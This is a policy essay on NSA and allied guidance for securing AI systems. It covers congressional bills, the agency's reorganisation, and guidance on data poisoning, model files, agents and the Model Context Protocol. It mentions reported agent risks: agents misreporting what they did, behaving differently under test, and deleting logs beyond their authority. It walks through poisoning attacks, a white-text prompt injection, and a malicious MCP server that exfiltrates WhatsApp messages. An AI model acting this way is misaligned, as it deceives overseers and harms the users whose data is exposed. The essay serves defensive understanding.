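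None of this was in the law that Congress passed that December. The Senate Intelligence Committee tried again the next summer. Section 607 of its 2025 bill would have had the centre set up a test-bed with researchers and the leading AI companies, according to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Congress enacted the theft guidance but left out the test-bed again. A small part of the idea may have survived in section 6601, which lets the director provide computing resources to outside organisations that help with the guidance.

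The Senate Intelligence Committee made a third attempt in May 2026, in section 704 of its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). This version keeps the subsidy, the publication rules and the requirement for the developer's consent as they were in 2024, but drops the contract incentives and the coordination with NIST. It adds testing before a model's release. After the tests, the director would have to share relevant guidance with developers on threats to the models and on how foreign states might use them for hacking, weapons design or surveillance. Developers would not have to follow this guidance.

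Section 704 has two drafting problems that must be fixed before it can work as intended. First, its instructions for renumbering section 6504 do not reflect the changes Congress made in December 2025. If Congress enacted them as written, section 6504 would have two paragraphs numbered (4), and the theft guidance would mistakenly refer to the rules for the test-bed. Second, section 704 directs the NSA to use computing resources provided under Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Negotiators can easily fix both problems, but the errors suggest that the committee carried over old text without much revision.

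The NSA may not need section 704. The open-ended function in section 6504 seems broad enough to cover a test-bed, and the director can already offer computing resources while preparing the theft guidance. The obstacle may be money, a lack of interest at the NSA, or developers' reluctance to give their weights to a spy agency. An order from Congress would help least with developers' reluctance, since they would still have to consent.

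Developers would have some reason to hesitate, because the NSA's hackers could exploit a flaw that researchers found in the test-bed, and the bill lets the agency restrict publication to protect classified information. Section 710 of the bill touches on this conflict. It would have the NSA director evaluate whether the Vulnerabilities Equities Process is good enough at identifying flaws in AI, and report the result to Congress. The government uses that process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for its own use.

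By mid-November 2026, Congress did not appear to have passed any of the relevant bills for fiscal year 2027. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its bill by 14 votes to 3, according to JNS's *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act*, and then placed it on the Senate calendar. The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version in July. ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* says the House version would "codify and expand" the centre, although the centre has been in statute since 2024. The article gives no details, so it is unclear whether the House wants a test-bed.

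In each of the past two years, the intelligence act became law as part of the annual defence act, so progress on the defence bill is probably the better guide to its prospects. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version 18–9 on 12 June, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The full House passed its version 216–212 in July, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. In mid-November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still referred to the defence bill by its Senate number, which suggests it had not become law. If both chambers don't agree on a single text before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bills will lapse and the test-bed's supporters will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

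### Whether the centre can only advise

The centre has no power to make anyone follow its advice. Under section 6504, it writes guidance and promotes practices, but it cannot inspect a system, order a repair or keep a vulnerable model off a network. A programme manager who ignores its advice on backdoors does not break section 6504. The department can choose to make the advice binding by writing it into contracts or its own rules.

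The director of the NSA, however, has more authority in a second role, as National Manager for National Security Systems. NSA directors have held this role since 1990, overseeing the security of those systems across the government. National Security Memorandum 8, which Biden signed in January 2022, allows the National Manager to issue directives that require an agency to take particular steps on its national security systems in response to a known or reasonably suspected threat or weakness.

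Suppose the centre discovered that a popular image-recognition model contained a backdoor, and that several agencies had built vehicle detectors on it. The centre could publish a warning. The director, acting as National Manager, could order the agencies to remove the model from every national security system where they had installed it, based on evidence from the centre's staff.

This authority covers many of the AI systems that matter most in a war, including detectors built into weapons and language models that summarise secret reports. A system that a contractor operates for an agency can also count as a national security system. The Senate Intelligence Committee apparently expects the National Manager to have a part in AI security, because section 703 of its 2027 bill would have that official help set up a process for tracking attacks on AI in the intelligence agencies.

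The authority still has large gaps. Federal law excludes routine administrative and business systems from it, such as those for payroll, personnel and ordinary logistics, unless they handle classified information. An attacker who used prompt injection on a chatbot that handles travel claims might reach a lot of personal data without touching a national security system. The authority also doesn't cover a company's own network, even if the company is training a military model on it. The director could order an agency to stop using a poisoned detector, but not order the contractor to check its training images.

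Commercial AI developers are the hardest case because they own the models that a hostile state would most like to steal, and the director has no general power to tell them how to protect their weights. Section 6601 therefore deals with the theft of AI largely through guidance that these companies can decline to follow, so the objection that the NSA can only advise is correct for them.

The National Manager can issue directives in response to a threat or a weakness, but officials elsewhere in the department decide whether a new AI system may run. The director might also hesitate to use the power. According to Infobae, the director answers to both the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence, and an order to switch off a useful AI system would be unwelcome to a defence secretary who has made rapid AI adoption a priority. The NSA does not have to publish its directives, so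 outsiders can't check whether any have dealt with AI.

### The NSA reorganisation

The centre's place in the NSA became uncertain in September 2026, when General Joshua Rudd, the director since March, told staff about the agency's biggest reorganisation in at least a decade. He plans five "mission centers" for AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence. A former official told the Washington Post that their heads would effectively have a deputy director's powers. The changes were due to begin in October, according to *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

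Reports differ on how much of the old structure will survive. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reports that the mission centres will replace the existing directorates. Infobae leaves open whether they will replace the agency's present divisions or be added above them. Matishak also reported that it was unclear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the AI security centre's parent. In November the NSA's public page still placed the AI security centre there, but this is weak evidence about the reorganisation, because the agency updates that page only lightly and the change had only just begun.

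The AI security centre could plausibly end up in either the new mission centre for cybersecurity or the new one for AI. In the cybersecurity centre, it would stay close to the people who defend networks and deal with contractors. In the AI centre, it would work beside more of the agency's AI specialists, but defending AI might have to compete with using it. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* presents the reorganisation as a response to Trump's June 2026 memorandum, which ordered the intelligence agencies to buy and deploy AI faster. An AI mission centre set up for that purpose may resist security work that could delay deployment.

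The law partly limits Rudd's choices. Section 6504 requires the AI security centre to be "within the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center". If Rudd abolished the Collaboration Center or moved the AI security centre out of it, the structure would no longer match the statute, and the NSA's lawyers would probably want Congress to amend the law. The law also bars him from closing the AI security centre before December 2027. He could much more easily move its best people, since the law does not protect any particular job.

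The centres' new leaders will decide much of this. Matishak reported in September that Rudd had already chosen some of the heads, including the one for AI, and that the five centres were supposed to be fully working by January 2027. ExecutiveBiz added that the NSA had not announced the heads' names and that the heads still had to submit plans for their organisations.

The NSA's record gives little confidence that the move will go smoothly. About ten years ago, the agency combined its offensive and defensive organisations under a plan called NSA21, which many current and former officials consider a failure that added bureaucratic confusion. It later abandoned another plan, EVO25. According to Matishak's sources, Rudd and his deputy expect the present changes to "break things" and intend to adjust as they go. Contractors who rely on the Collaboration Center could find that their usual contacts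 have moved, at least for a few months.

### The British laboratory

Britain announced its Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024, a month before section 6504 became law. Pat McFadden, then a senior Cabinet Office minister, launched it at a NATO conference on cyber defence in London. The government provided an initial £8.22 million and invited companies to add to it. That is a modest sum, which would pay for about 80 researchers for one year at £100,000 each, before the cost of any computers. The NSA centre's budget is not public.

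The founding partners come from inside and outside government. They include GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, and its National Cyber Security Centre, along with the foreign office and the science department. The University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) are also partners, as is Plexal, a company that works with start-ups. The Ministry of Defence is one partner among many, represented by its research arm, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, whereas the NSA centre is part of an agency within the US defence department.

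The British laboratory also has a broader subject than the NSA centre. It studies how AI affects national security, including how hostile states use AI to attack ordinary networks and how defenders use AI to stop them. Section 6504 covers attacks on AI systems. The laboratory could therefore study AI-written malware as part of its main work, while the NSA centre would have to justify the same project under its open-ended function.

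The laboratory mainly supports research and new companies, while official advice comes from the National Cyber Security Centre. The Centre led the development of international guidelines on secure AI development, released in November 2023, which the NSA also endorsed. The laboratory's research output is harder to measure because its partners publish under their own names and have other funding. For example, researchers from the Turing and the AI Security Institute worked on the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, but that alone is not enough to credit the laboratory.

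The laboratory brings universities and companies into security research in a way that is closer to the test-bed the Senate committee keeps proposing than to the existing NSA centre. It is also easier to close, because ministers set it up without an act of Parliament and could end it without the kind of report that the NSA director would have to send Congress.

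## NSA guidance on deployment, data and suppliers

Much of the NSA's public advice on protecting AI systems is in three publications, none of which is binding. The NSA centre led the first two, on installing a model from another developer (April 2024) and on data security (May 2025). The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the NSA, wrote the third, on AI supply chains, and the NSA co-signed a revised version in March 2026.

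### Running a model that someone else built

The centre's first publication was *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). NSA wrote it with the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is intended for owners of national security systems and for defence contractors that install and run AI from an outside developer (NSA, 2024). It covers, for example, a contractor that installs a vehicle detector on its own servers, but not one whose staff only use a commercial chatbot over the internet.

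The agencies are concerned about attackers who want to steal a model's weights or data, or take over a working system for their own purposes. Their advice covers data poisoning, backdoors, malicious code in model files, prompt injection and model inversion. It has little on evasion beyond general recommendations to check inputs and test models against attack.

Before installation, the buyer should ask the developer for a threat model, a written account of who might attack the system and how, and should put security requirements in the contract. The person responsible for the organisation's cybersecurity should also be responsible for the AI system, so that someone in security reviews it.

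When the model file arrives, the buyer should check that no one has altered it. The buyer can do this by calculating the file's cryptographic hash, a short string derived from its contents, and comparing it with the hash the developer published. With SHA-256, a common method, the string is 256 bits long, and changing one weight in the model produces a completely different string. Nobody has found a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. But an intruder who controls the developer's website could replace both the file and the published hash.

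A digital signature closes that gap. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with a matching public key. An intruder without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for a doctored file. The signature proves only that the file is unchanged since signing. If an enemy had slipped the yellow-triangle pictures into the training data, the developer would unknowingly sign a backdoored model, and every later check would succeed. The checks would also succeed if an employee tampered with the model before signing, or if a thief used the secret key to sign a doctored file.

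The agencies advise organisations to inspect a new model in a separate development zone before running it on their main network, because some model files can run program code when someone loads them. Staff should then run the model in a container or virtual machine, which walls a program off from the rest of the computer, behind a firewall that allows only approved connections. This makes it much harder for hostile code to reach other systems or send data out. Isolation does not change the model's answers, so a backdoored detector will still mislabel a tank.

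The agencies recommend encrypting the weights on disk and keeping the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys. They also suggest requiring at least two people to access the weights. These measures work well against disk theft or a single dishonest employee. But a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to use them, so an intruder with full control of the running machine may be able to copy them from memory.

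Encryption also doesn't stop attackers from extracting a model through queries. The agencies advise returning only the minimum data that a task requires, mainly to hinder model inversion. Returning less also slows extraction. When the simple linear classifier returned exact scores, 10,001 queries were enough to copy it. If it returned only "tank" or "not tank", each answer would provide at most one bit of information, and the attacker would need far more queries. The attacker could still train a rough substitute on the labels, and an analyst may need the confidence scores that this advice would remove.

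Access controls give each person only the permissions their job requires. The agencies want administrators to use dedicated, hardened computers and a login method that resists phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into revealing a password. These measures keep out many intruders and limit the damage a junior employee could do, but they do not stop an authorised administrator who decides to help the enemy.

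Input checks reject or clean suspicious material before it reaches the model. A program can easily refuse a file of the wrong type or strip invisible text from a web page. Planted instructions in ordinary language are harder to catch because they can be phrased in so many ways. A basic input check will also let through a photograph of a tank under a patterned tarpaulin, because it is a valid photograph.

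The agencies also recommend logging inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and setting up automatic alerts. A burst of repetitive queries might mean that someone is trying to copy the model or find an input that fools it. Logging helps staff notice such an attack and investigate it later, but a patient attacker can spread the queries over months, and an input that successfully fools the model leaves nothing unusual in the log.

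When a new version of the model arrives, the organisation should repeat its full evaluation of accuracy, performance and security, and keep the previous version so it can roll back if necessary. Retesting catches updates that make the model worse overall, as crude poisoning does. A model with a backdoor will probably pass, because the testers don't know which input triggers it. The organisation could then trust that version and later roll back to it.

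### Keeping training data clean

In May 2025, the centre released NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which covers one of the subjects it had promised a year earlier to address. The same agencies co-wrote it, except Canada's. The NSA (2025) recommended it especially to system owners and administrators in the department, national security systems and the defence industrial base. The sheet itself also lists civilian agencies and critical infrastructure operators as intended readers.

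The guidance lists ten general practices. Several, such as encryption, certified storage devices and secure deletion, apply to any sensitive data. The agencies also recommend usually giving a model's output the same classification as its input, so a model's summary of secret reports would also be secret.

Provenance tracking is more useful against poisoning. A provenance record lists where each item of data came from and what has happened to it since. The agencies recommend a signed database that allows additions but no changes to earlier entries. Engineers often build such a database by including the previous entry's hash in each new hash:

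hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ the previous hash, and H the hash function. If someone alters entry 200, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. The alteration is easy to detect if someone has kept a signed copy of a later hash. If a supplier turns out to be hostile, the engineers can also use the record to find all its pictures and retrain the model without them. But even an accurate record of a picture's origin does not show whether the picture is poisoned.

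The agencies want the original data signed, and each later revision signed by the person who made it. They recommend signature methods that would resist a quantum computer, since a large one could forge many of today's signatures. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that in December 2026 the NSA urged the agencies that run national security systems to move to such methods. It also reports that Anthropic claims to have found a method that quantum computers could use even against newer encryption, though specialists still consider these threats largely hypothetical. Mislabelled pictures are a much more immediate danger to a contractor's training data than forged signatures.

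The agencies then examine three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift.

The supply-chain part explains how an attacker can poison a public image collection by buying expired domains that are still on its list of web addresses. The agencies call this split-view poisoning, because the person who made the list and those who later download the images see different things. They estimate that an attacker can often buy enough of a collection to poison it effectively for roughly $1,000. For COYO-700M, a collection of captioned images, the cost could be as low as $60. These estimates seem to come from 2023 research, so prices may have changed, but even $10,000 would be trivial for a foreign intelligence service.

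Hashes work unusually well against this attack. The list's curator attaches a hash to each picture when adding it, and the downloader discards any picture that no longer matches its hash. Someone who buys an expired domain cannot make a malicious picture with the original hash. However, the check also rejects pictures that have changed harmlessly, such as those a website has compressed to save space, and it cannot detect pictures that were already malicious when the curator added them.

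Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because it publishes copies of its text twice a month at known times. An attacker can insert false text just before a copy is made, hoping that editors won't remove it in time. The agencies cite an estimate that an attacker could poison up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia could make the attack harder by copying pages in random order, or by holding back new edits until someone has reviewed them, though the agencies admit that reviewers could miss subtle hostile edits.

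Data crawled from the web is the hardest to protect, because it has no curator and no original version to hash. The agencies suggest accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, which would be more expensive for an attacker to arrange. They advise organisations not to use crawled data they cannot check properly. A contractor with its own drone footage could follow that advice, but developers of large language models could hardly do so, because they depend on enormous amounts of web text.

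The part on maliciously modified data recommends screening out unusual examples before training and comparing several models. If engineers train five detectors on different data and one labels a tank as a truck, the disagreement may reveal the poisoning. Comparing models works poorly if all five began from the same poisoned model. Despite its title, this part also covers missing labels, unrepresentative samples and accidental duplicates, which can ruin a detector even without an enemy.

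The agencies' suggestion to add clean examples to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned ones now looks doubtful for language models. In experiments that Souly and colleagues published five months later, extra clean data hardly weakened the researchers' poisoning attacks on such models. The experiments did not test image detectors, so the advice may still help protect those.

Data drift is a gradual change in the inputs that makes a model less accurate. A vehicle detector trained on summer footage may get worse in autumn as the leaves change colour. The agencies want operators to distinguish drift from attack. As a rule of thumb, they say a slow decline is more likely to be drift, and a sudden, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack.

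The rule can misclassify both drift and attacks. One of the agencies' examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would cause a sudden change without an attacker. An enemy could make an attack look like drift by poisoning the data a little at a time, and a well-made backdoor doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Monitoring is still worthwhile because a model that is getting worse needs attention whatever the cause.

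Both sheets are labeled "Ver. 1.0". As of July 2026, the NSA's online list of AI news showed no revision of either. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the list also omitted the supply-chain guidance that the agency had co-signed in March.

### Questions for suppliers

The third publication began as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), which the Australian Signals Directorate issued alone in October 2025. The directorate was worried that complex supply chains make backdoors easier to hide, and asked South Korea's intelligence service to join a new version, according to the South Korean newspaper 아시아경제's *국정원, 해외 사이버안보기관과 AI 공급망 위험·완화방안 발표*. MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) reported on 5 March 2026 that agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom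 and the United States had revised and co-signed it. The NSA signed as an agency, and the text does not mention its AI security centre.

The revision was fairly modest and kept most of the original structure. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists the agencies' changes, which include added advice on assessing suppliers, updating risk management, quarantining outside data and testing a model's performance. The guidance is intended for a broader audience than the two NSA sheets and covers any organisation that develops or deploys AI, even one that outsources everything except the training data.

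*Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, published by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), divides the supply chain into five components and lists one or more key questions for each that buyers can ask a vendor.

| Component | What the buyer should find out |
|---|---|
| Data | Where the training data came from, how the vendor ensures its quality and guards against tampering, and what limits the damage if the model leaks it |
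| Model | How the vendor verifies saved files, rules out malicious changes and hidden malware, and prepares the model for unusual inputs |
| Software | How the vendor keeps program libraries from introducing new weaknesses |
| Infrastructure and hardware | How the vendor limits the openings that AI chips, drivers and firmware give an attacker |
| Third-party services | How the vendor avoids harm from poor security at other companies |

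The agencies also tell buyers to require an AI bill of materials, a list of what went into a system, such as its data sources, models and software. If researchers find that someone poisoned an image collection, a buyer can use the list to quickly check whether its detector is affected. The list can omit components the vendor doesn't know about, and listing a data source does not guarantee that its data is clean. In May 2026, CISA and the G7 countries published voluntary guidance on the minimum contents of these lists, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CISA, G7 release guidance for AI software ‘ingredients list’* (2026).

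Buyers should put other protections in the contract, such as a right to audit the vendor, limits on training with the buyer's data, and a duty to report weaknesses and incidents. An audit right is probably more useful than any of the questions in the table, because a vendor can answer all of them with confident assurances. NCSC-NZ and its partners also advise buyers to consider who owns a supplier, since control can change. The Australian directorate has since issued guidance that treats foreign control of AI vendors as a matter for company boards, according to iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says*.

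The guidance covers dangerous model files in more detail than the 2024 sheet does. The agencies recommend formats that hold only weights and cannot run code, and say that these rarely have significant drawbacks. These formats remove the most direct route for malware, though someone can still hide pieces of it among the weights for other software to reassemble. Deleting some of the weights (pruning) or training the model further can break up the hidden malware, but often makes the model less accurate. Neither method reliably removes a backdoor, because the backdoor is part of what the model has learned.

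Some of these threats have already happened. The agencies cite 2025 research in which malicious model files still got past the security checks on popular sharing sites. They also describe an AI library that attackers compromised in 2024. People who installed it also got cryptocurrency-mining software without knowing it.

The evidence of poisoning is weaker. The agencies write that joint reporting on data security "confirmed" that adversaries are already poisoning training data. They appear to mean the NSA centre's May 2025 sheet, which explains how this could be done and what it would cost but describes no actual case. They also mention research in which several organisations had been victims, but name neither the research nor the organisations.

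### A contractor buys a vehicle detector

Suppose a defence contractor has to supply the Army with software that finds vehicles in drone footage. The company buys a general image-recognition model, adapts it with its own pictures, and installs the result. It follows all three publications closely.

Before buying, the buyer asks the vendor for a threat model, a bill of materials and a certificate about the training data. The bill of materials includes a public list of web images, and the vendor certifies that the data contained no known compromised material. The NSA centre's sheet calls for no more than this, and an honest vendor probably couldn't certify more. If an attacker bought one of the expired domains on the image list and nobody noticed, the model may still have a backdoor even though the certificate is accurate.

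The contractor then downloads the model, verifies the vendor's signature and opens the file on an isolated computer. It accepts only a format that cannot run code, and also scans the file. These checks would catch a file that an attacker had swapped on the vendor's website, and very probably one with ordinary malware added, but not a backdoor that the model learned in training.

Next, the contractor gathers 50,000 drone images and pays a subcontractor to draw boxes around the vehicles and label them. It hashes every picture on arrival, records who made each label, and restricts who can change one. Before training, it checks the database's certificate and would stop if the check failed. If an intruder relabelled tanks as trucks overnight, the contractor would discover it in the morning. But the record would still be valid if a dishonest worker at the subcontractor had mislabelled the pictures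 in the first place. The contractor could have a second person label a random sample. If the worker had mislabelled only 100 pictures, a sample of 1,000 would include two of them on average and would miss them all about 13 per cent of the time. Even if the check found one or two, they might look like honest mistakes.

Training on the new pictures may weaken a backdoor in the purchased model without removing it. The contractor tests the finished detector on pictures it has kept aside and hires outside experts to attack it. The experts find several weaknesses, which the contractor repairs, but nobody thinks to test the detector with a yellow triangle on a roof.

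At installation, the contractor encrypts the weights, keeps the keys in a security module and requires two people to approve access. This protects the weights well on a server in a guarded building. If the Army wants to run the detector on the drone itself, the drone has to carry the weights and some means of decrypting them over enemy territory. The NSA centre's 2024 sheet recommends disabling unnecessary hardware connections and shielding against leaked signals "as feasible". These measures would slow down an enemy who captured the drone but might not stop one with a good laboratory.

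In service, the system logs its inputs and outputs, and the contractor repeats its tests after every update. Then an enemy crew covers a tank with a patterned tarpaulin. The camera is working, the file is genuine and every signature is valid, but if the pattern works, the detector misses the tank. The monitoring software might show that detections have fallen, but the contractor has no independent count of the tanks, so it cannot easily tell whether the enemy has hidden them or moved them.

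### How much of this is specific to AI

Most of this advice is arguably ordinary cybersecurity applied to AI. The clearest example is the 2024 sheet, which recommends encryption, software updates, strong logins and firewalls. These would suit a payroll server equally well, and the agencies match many of their recommendations to existing general cybersecurity goals. The sheet ends with eight measures that the agencies consider particularly important. Only one, protecting the model weights, concerns something other software doesn't have, and it mostly involves guarding a valuable file.

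Sherman (2025) reached a similar conclusion about data in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. He compared the data in AI supply chains with established security practice and found that existing measures could reduce many of the risks. He warned against treating AI as separate from the networks and cloud services it runs on. But he found at least two risks that access controls and encryption do not address: poisoned training data, which requires ways of filtering the data, and backdoors in neural networks, which require new protections. His analysis did not cover AI agents.

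The ordinary security advice is still valuable. A spy who can copy a model's weights from an unsecured server has no reason to spend months reconstructing them through queries, and a contractor that skips software updates faces more serious risks than tarpaulins. The National Academies took much the same view in their report for the Air Force. An organisation with a limited budget would probably be right to start with the parts of the guidance it already knows.

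The later publications also recommend AI-specific measures that a traditional security team would not normally take, such as hashing each picture in a web collection, training several models to see whether they disagree, and studying a slow fall in accuracy for signs of an attack. The supply-chain guidance links its AI risks to NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning and leaves general supply-chain security largely to other publications.

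But the agencies are least certain about the problems most specific to AI. They recommend scanners for malicious models "if and when available". They say it is currently impractical to prescribe exact methods for filtering bad material from web-scale training data, and they warn that it can be hard to verify how well new AI security tools work. Their uncertainty is justified, since nobody has a dependable way to prove that a large model contains no backdoor. The advice is therefore much better at protecting the files and computers around a model than at protecting what the model has learned.

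The three publications give evasion the least attention. The supply-chain guidance recommends training models on adversarial examples and monitoring inputs and outputs, but the targets it mentions are spam filters and intrusion detectors. That emphasis makes sense for most companies. The department also has to detect objects that the enemy controls, and the publications offer little help to a drone operator looking at a disguised tank.

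### Whether anyone follows the advice

None of the three publications reports how many organisations have adopted its guidance. In its announcement, the NSA "encouraged" defence organisations to adopt the data practices but did not ask them to report whether they did. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages the same kinds of organisation only to "review" the sheet, and a contractor could ignore both requests without any public record of it.

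The advice has influenced other government agencies. Seven of them revised and signed the Australian guidance, and the G7's work on bills of materials supports one of its main recommendations. This is evidence that officials agree with one another, but it doesn't show whether a company that builds vehicle detectors checks the signatures on its model files.

The few figures on what happens in practice don't help much either. NCSC-NZ and its partners cite a survey in which most organisations had experienced AI-related data leaks, but they name neither the survey nor the organisations, and a company that followed all the advice can still have a leak. Audits that counted how many contractors verify their models, keep provenance records and retest after updates would be better evidence. But they would measure effort, and finding out whether the systems were any harder to fool would still require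 attacking them.

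## NSA guidance on AI agents and the tools they connect to

Unlike a language model that only writes text, an AI agent can search a database, send an email or change a file, using whatever permissions its owner has given it. Someone who plants instructions in a document that the agent processes may therefore be able to use those permissions without logging in. The NSA issued two publications on this problem in spring 2026. One is a general guide to agents, written with five other agencies. The other covers the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI systems to tools and data.

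### From a planted sentence to a data request

Suppose a supply clerk on an army base asks an agent to read three companies' quotations for tents and email each company about any missing details. The agent can open the folder of quotations, send email, and search the personnel database, which it can access because the colleague who built the agent also uses it for duty rosters. One quotation contains a line of white text on a white page, with instructions for any AI system to look up the night guards' names and phone numbers and include them in its reply.

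The clerk doesn't see the line, but several controls could stop the attack. Software could strip out invisible text before the model receives the document, though it would miss the same request in visible text. The model's training may lead it to ignore the line. If the model follows it, the agent sends a query to the personnel database. A list of permitted tools for each task would block the query, since buying tents doesn't require personnel records. The database could also reject the query if it checks which records the agent may access for this task. If the query succeeds, the clerk might still notice the phone numbers when approving the email, or a filter on outgoing mail might catch them. A log wouldn't prevent the leak, but it would help investigators find the quotation that caused it.

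Stripping text and training the model help only if the software or the model treats the line as suspicious. The tool list and the database check work even when the attack goes unnoticed, because they depend only on what the task needs. Security engineers call this weakness a "confused deputy", meaning a program with broad authority that uses it on behalf of someone who has none.

### Five groups of risk

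The general guide is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), released on 30 April. The centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate, wrote it with the NSA, CISA and the cyber agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), it contains more than 100 recommendations and is not legally binding. The NSA (2026) encouraged organisations in the defence sector to adopt the guide's measures.

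The agencies divide the risks into five groups and illustrate each with an invented case. Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access. In the example, a company lets a purchasing agent use its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because they record every action under the agent's trusted identity.

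Design and configuration risks come from mistakes in setting up the system. For example, a customer-support agent might check its permissions only at startup and rely on the saved result all day. An attacker who compromises one of the agent's components can exploit that old approval, and weak barriers between systems let the attacker move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Behaviour risks arise when agents do something their owners did not intend. An agent told to keep a server running might disable security updates because they require a restart. In another example, an employee asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, although the employee has no authority over them. The agencies also warn that agents may misreport what they have done or behave differently during a test.

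Structural risks arise when many agents and tools depend on one another. If one agent invents a fact, others may accept and act on it. Agents also choose tools partly by their written descriptions, and the agencies warn that persuasive descriptions get tools chosen more often. Accountability risks can make errors hard to trace. When several agents contribute to a wrong payment, investigators may struggle to identify which one caused it, because the logs are long, scattered and repetitive, and the same request may produce a different action next time.

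These groups overlap considerably. The agencies list the deleted firewall logs under behaviour, but they attribute the deletion to the agent's permissions. The guide also covers more than counter-AI as Congress defined it, because it includes mistakes that involve no adversary, such as an agent accidentally disabling updates. That breadth is sensible for someone running an agent, since narrow permissions limit the damage from both attacks and mistakes.

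### Advice from design to daily operation

The recommendations are ordered by stage, from an agent's design to its use. Designers should give every agent its own identity and cryptographic keys and list it in a register, and other systems should refuse any unregistered agent. Designers should also rank sources of text by trust and divide work among agents with narrow jobs, so that the agent that reads quotations cannot send email. This division is much less useful if the reading agent copies the planted line into its notes and the emailing agent then processes those notes.

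During development, the agencies want engineers to attack the agent in an isolated environment and test it with different tools and levels of independence. They recommend a list of approved tools and a ban on agents changing their own permissions. They suggest requiring several agents to agree before a moderately risky action, and a person to approve it as well when the stakes are high. Agreement among agents may add little protection if they all run on the same model, since a sentence that fools one will probably fool the others.

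An organisation should deploy the agent with few permissions and little independence, then extend both as it gathers evidence. The agent should stop and ask a person when it is uncertain, and it should not be able to write to its own logs. Once the agent is in service, staff should record its tool calls and internal steps as well as its final answers. They should issue credentials for sensitive actions only when the agent needs them, and check its authority for every request.

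The agencies also want people to approve actions that are hard to reverse or where a mistake would have serious consequences. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decides for itself could skip the check. Approvals take staff time, and a clerk who has to approve two hundred emails a day will probably stop reading them carefully. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) reports that at a conference in October, a customs official said a person must always be involved, while Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department doubted that agencies had the resources to keep someone involved at every step.

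The guide is less clear about which tasks are suitable. In the introduction, the agencies write that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". In the conclusion, however, they advise deploying agents gradually, "beginning with" low-risk tasks, which allows an organisation to move on to riskier work once it has gained experience. The agencies' advice on approving high-stakes actions suggests that they expect some organisations to do so. They also recommend considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since an organisation may be able to simplify or abolish the task.

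### How the Model Context Protocol works

The AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a shared message format for connecting agents to tools. Developers can connect a tool through MCP without inventing a new format for every model that might use it. The NSA centre published its sheet on the protocol on 20 May 2026, warning that established defences do not adequately address some of the risks of agents that use it (NSA, 2026).

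NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes how a request passes through the system. The clerk types a request into an application, which passes it to the language model. The model produces a structured request for the quotations. Software called the MCP client turns this into an MCP message and sends it to an MCP server. The server matches the message to one of its tools, such as a program that opens files in a folder. The tool runs, and its result returns through the server and client to the model, which may then request another tool or answer the clerk.

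Besides what the clerk types, the model receives text from the server, including descriptions of the available tools, which help it choose between them, and the results the tools return. Either can contain a planted instruction. One application may connect to several servers, so text from a malicious server can influence how the model uses a legitimate one.

Researchers demonstrated this with an MCP server for the messaging service WhatsApp. They connected a second, malicious server to the same client, and its tool description caused the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. The malicious server showed a harmless description when the user installed it and switched to the hostile one after its second use, so a user who had read and approved the original would have had no warning.

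### Gaps in the protocol and faults in its use

Some of the weaknesses the NSA describes are in the MCP specification, so they affect every product that does not add its own protection. Others are mistakes in particular products, which their developers can fix without waiting for a new version of the specification.

| Area | Gap in the protocol | Fault or risk in implementations |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and access | No rule for tying a session to an identity, and no way to exchange role-based permissions at the start | Many have no login, and others don't separate permission to read from permission to delete |
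| Access tokens | Authorisation is optional, with no required expiry or cancellation | A stolen or old token may keep working |
| User consent | The protocol cannot enforce it | A trusted server can often gain new abilities without asking the user again |
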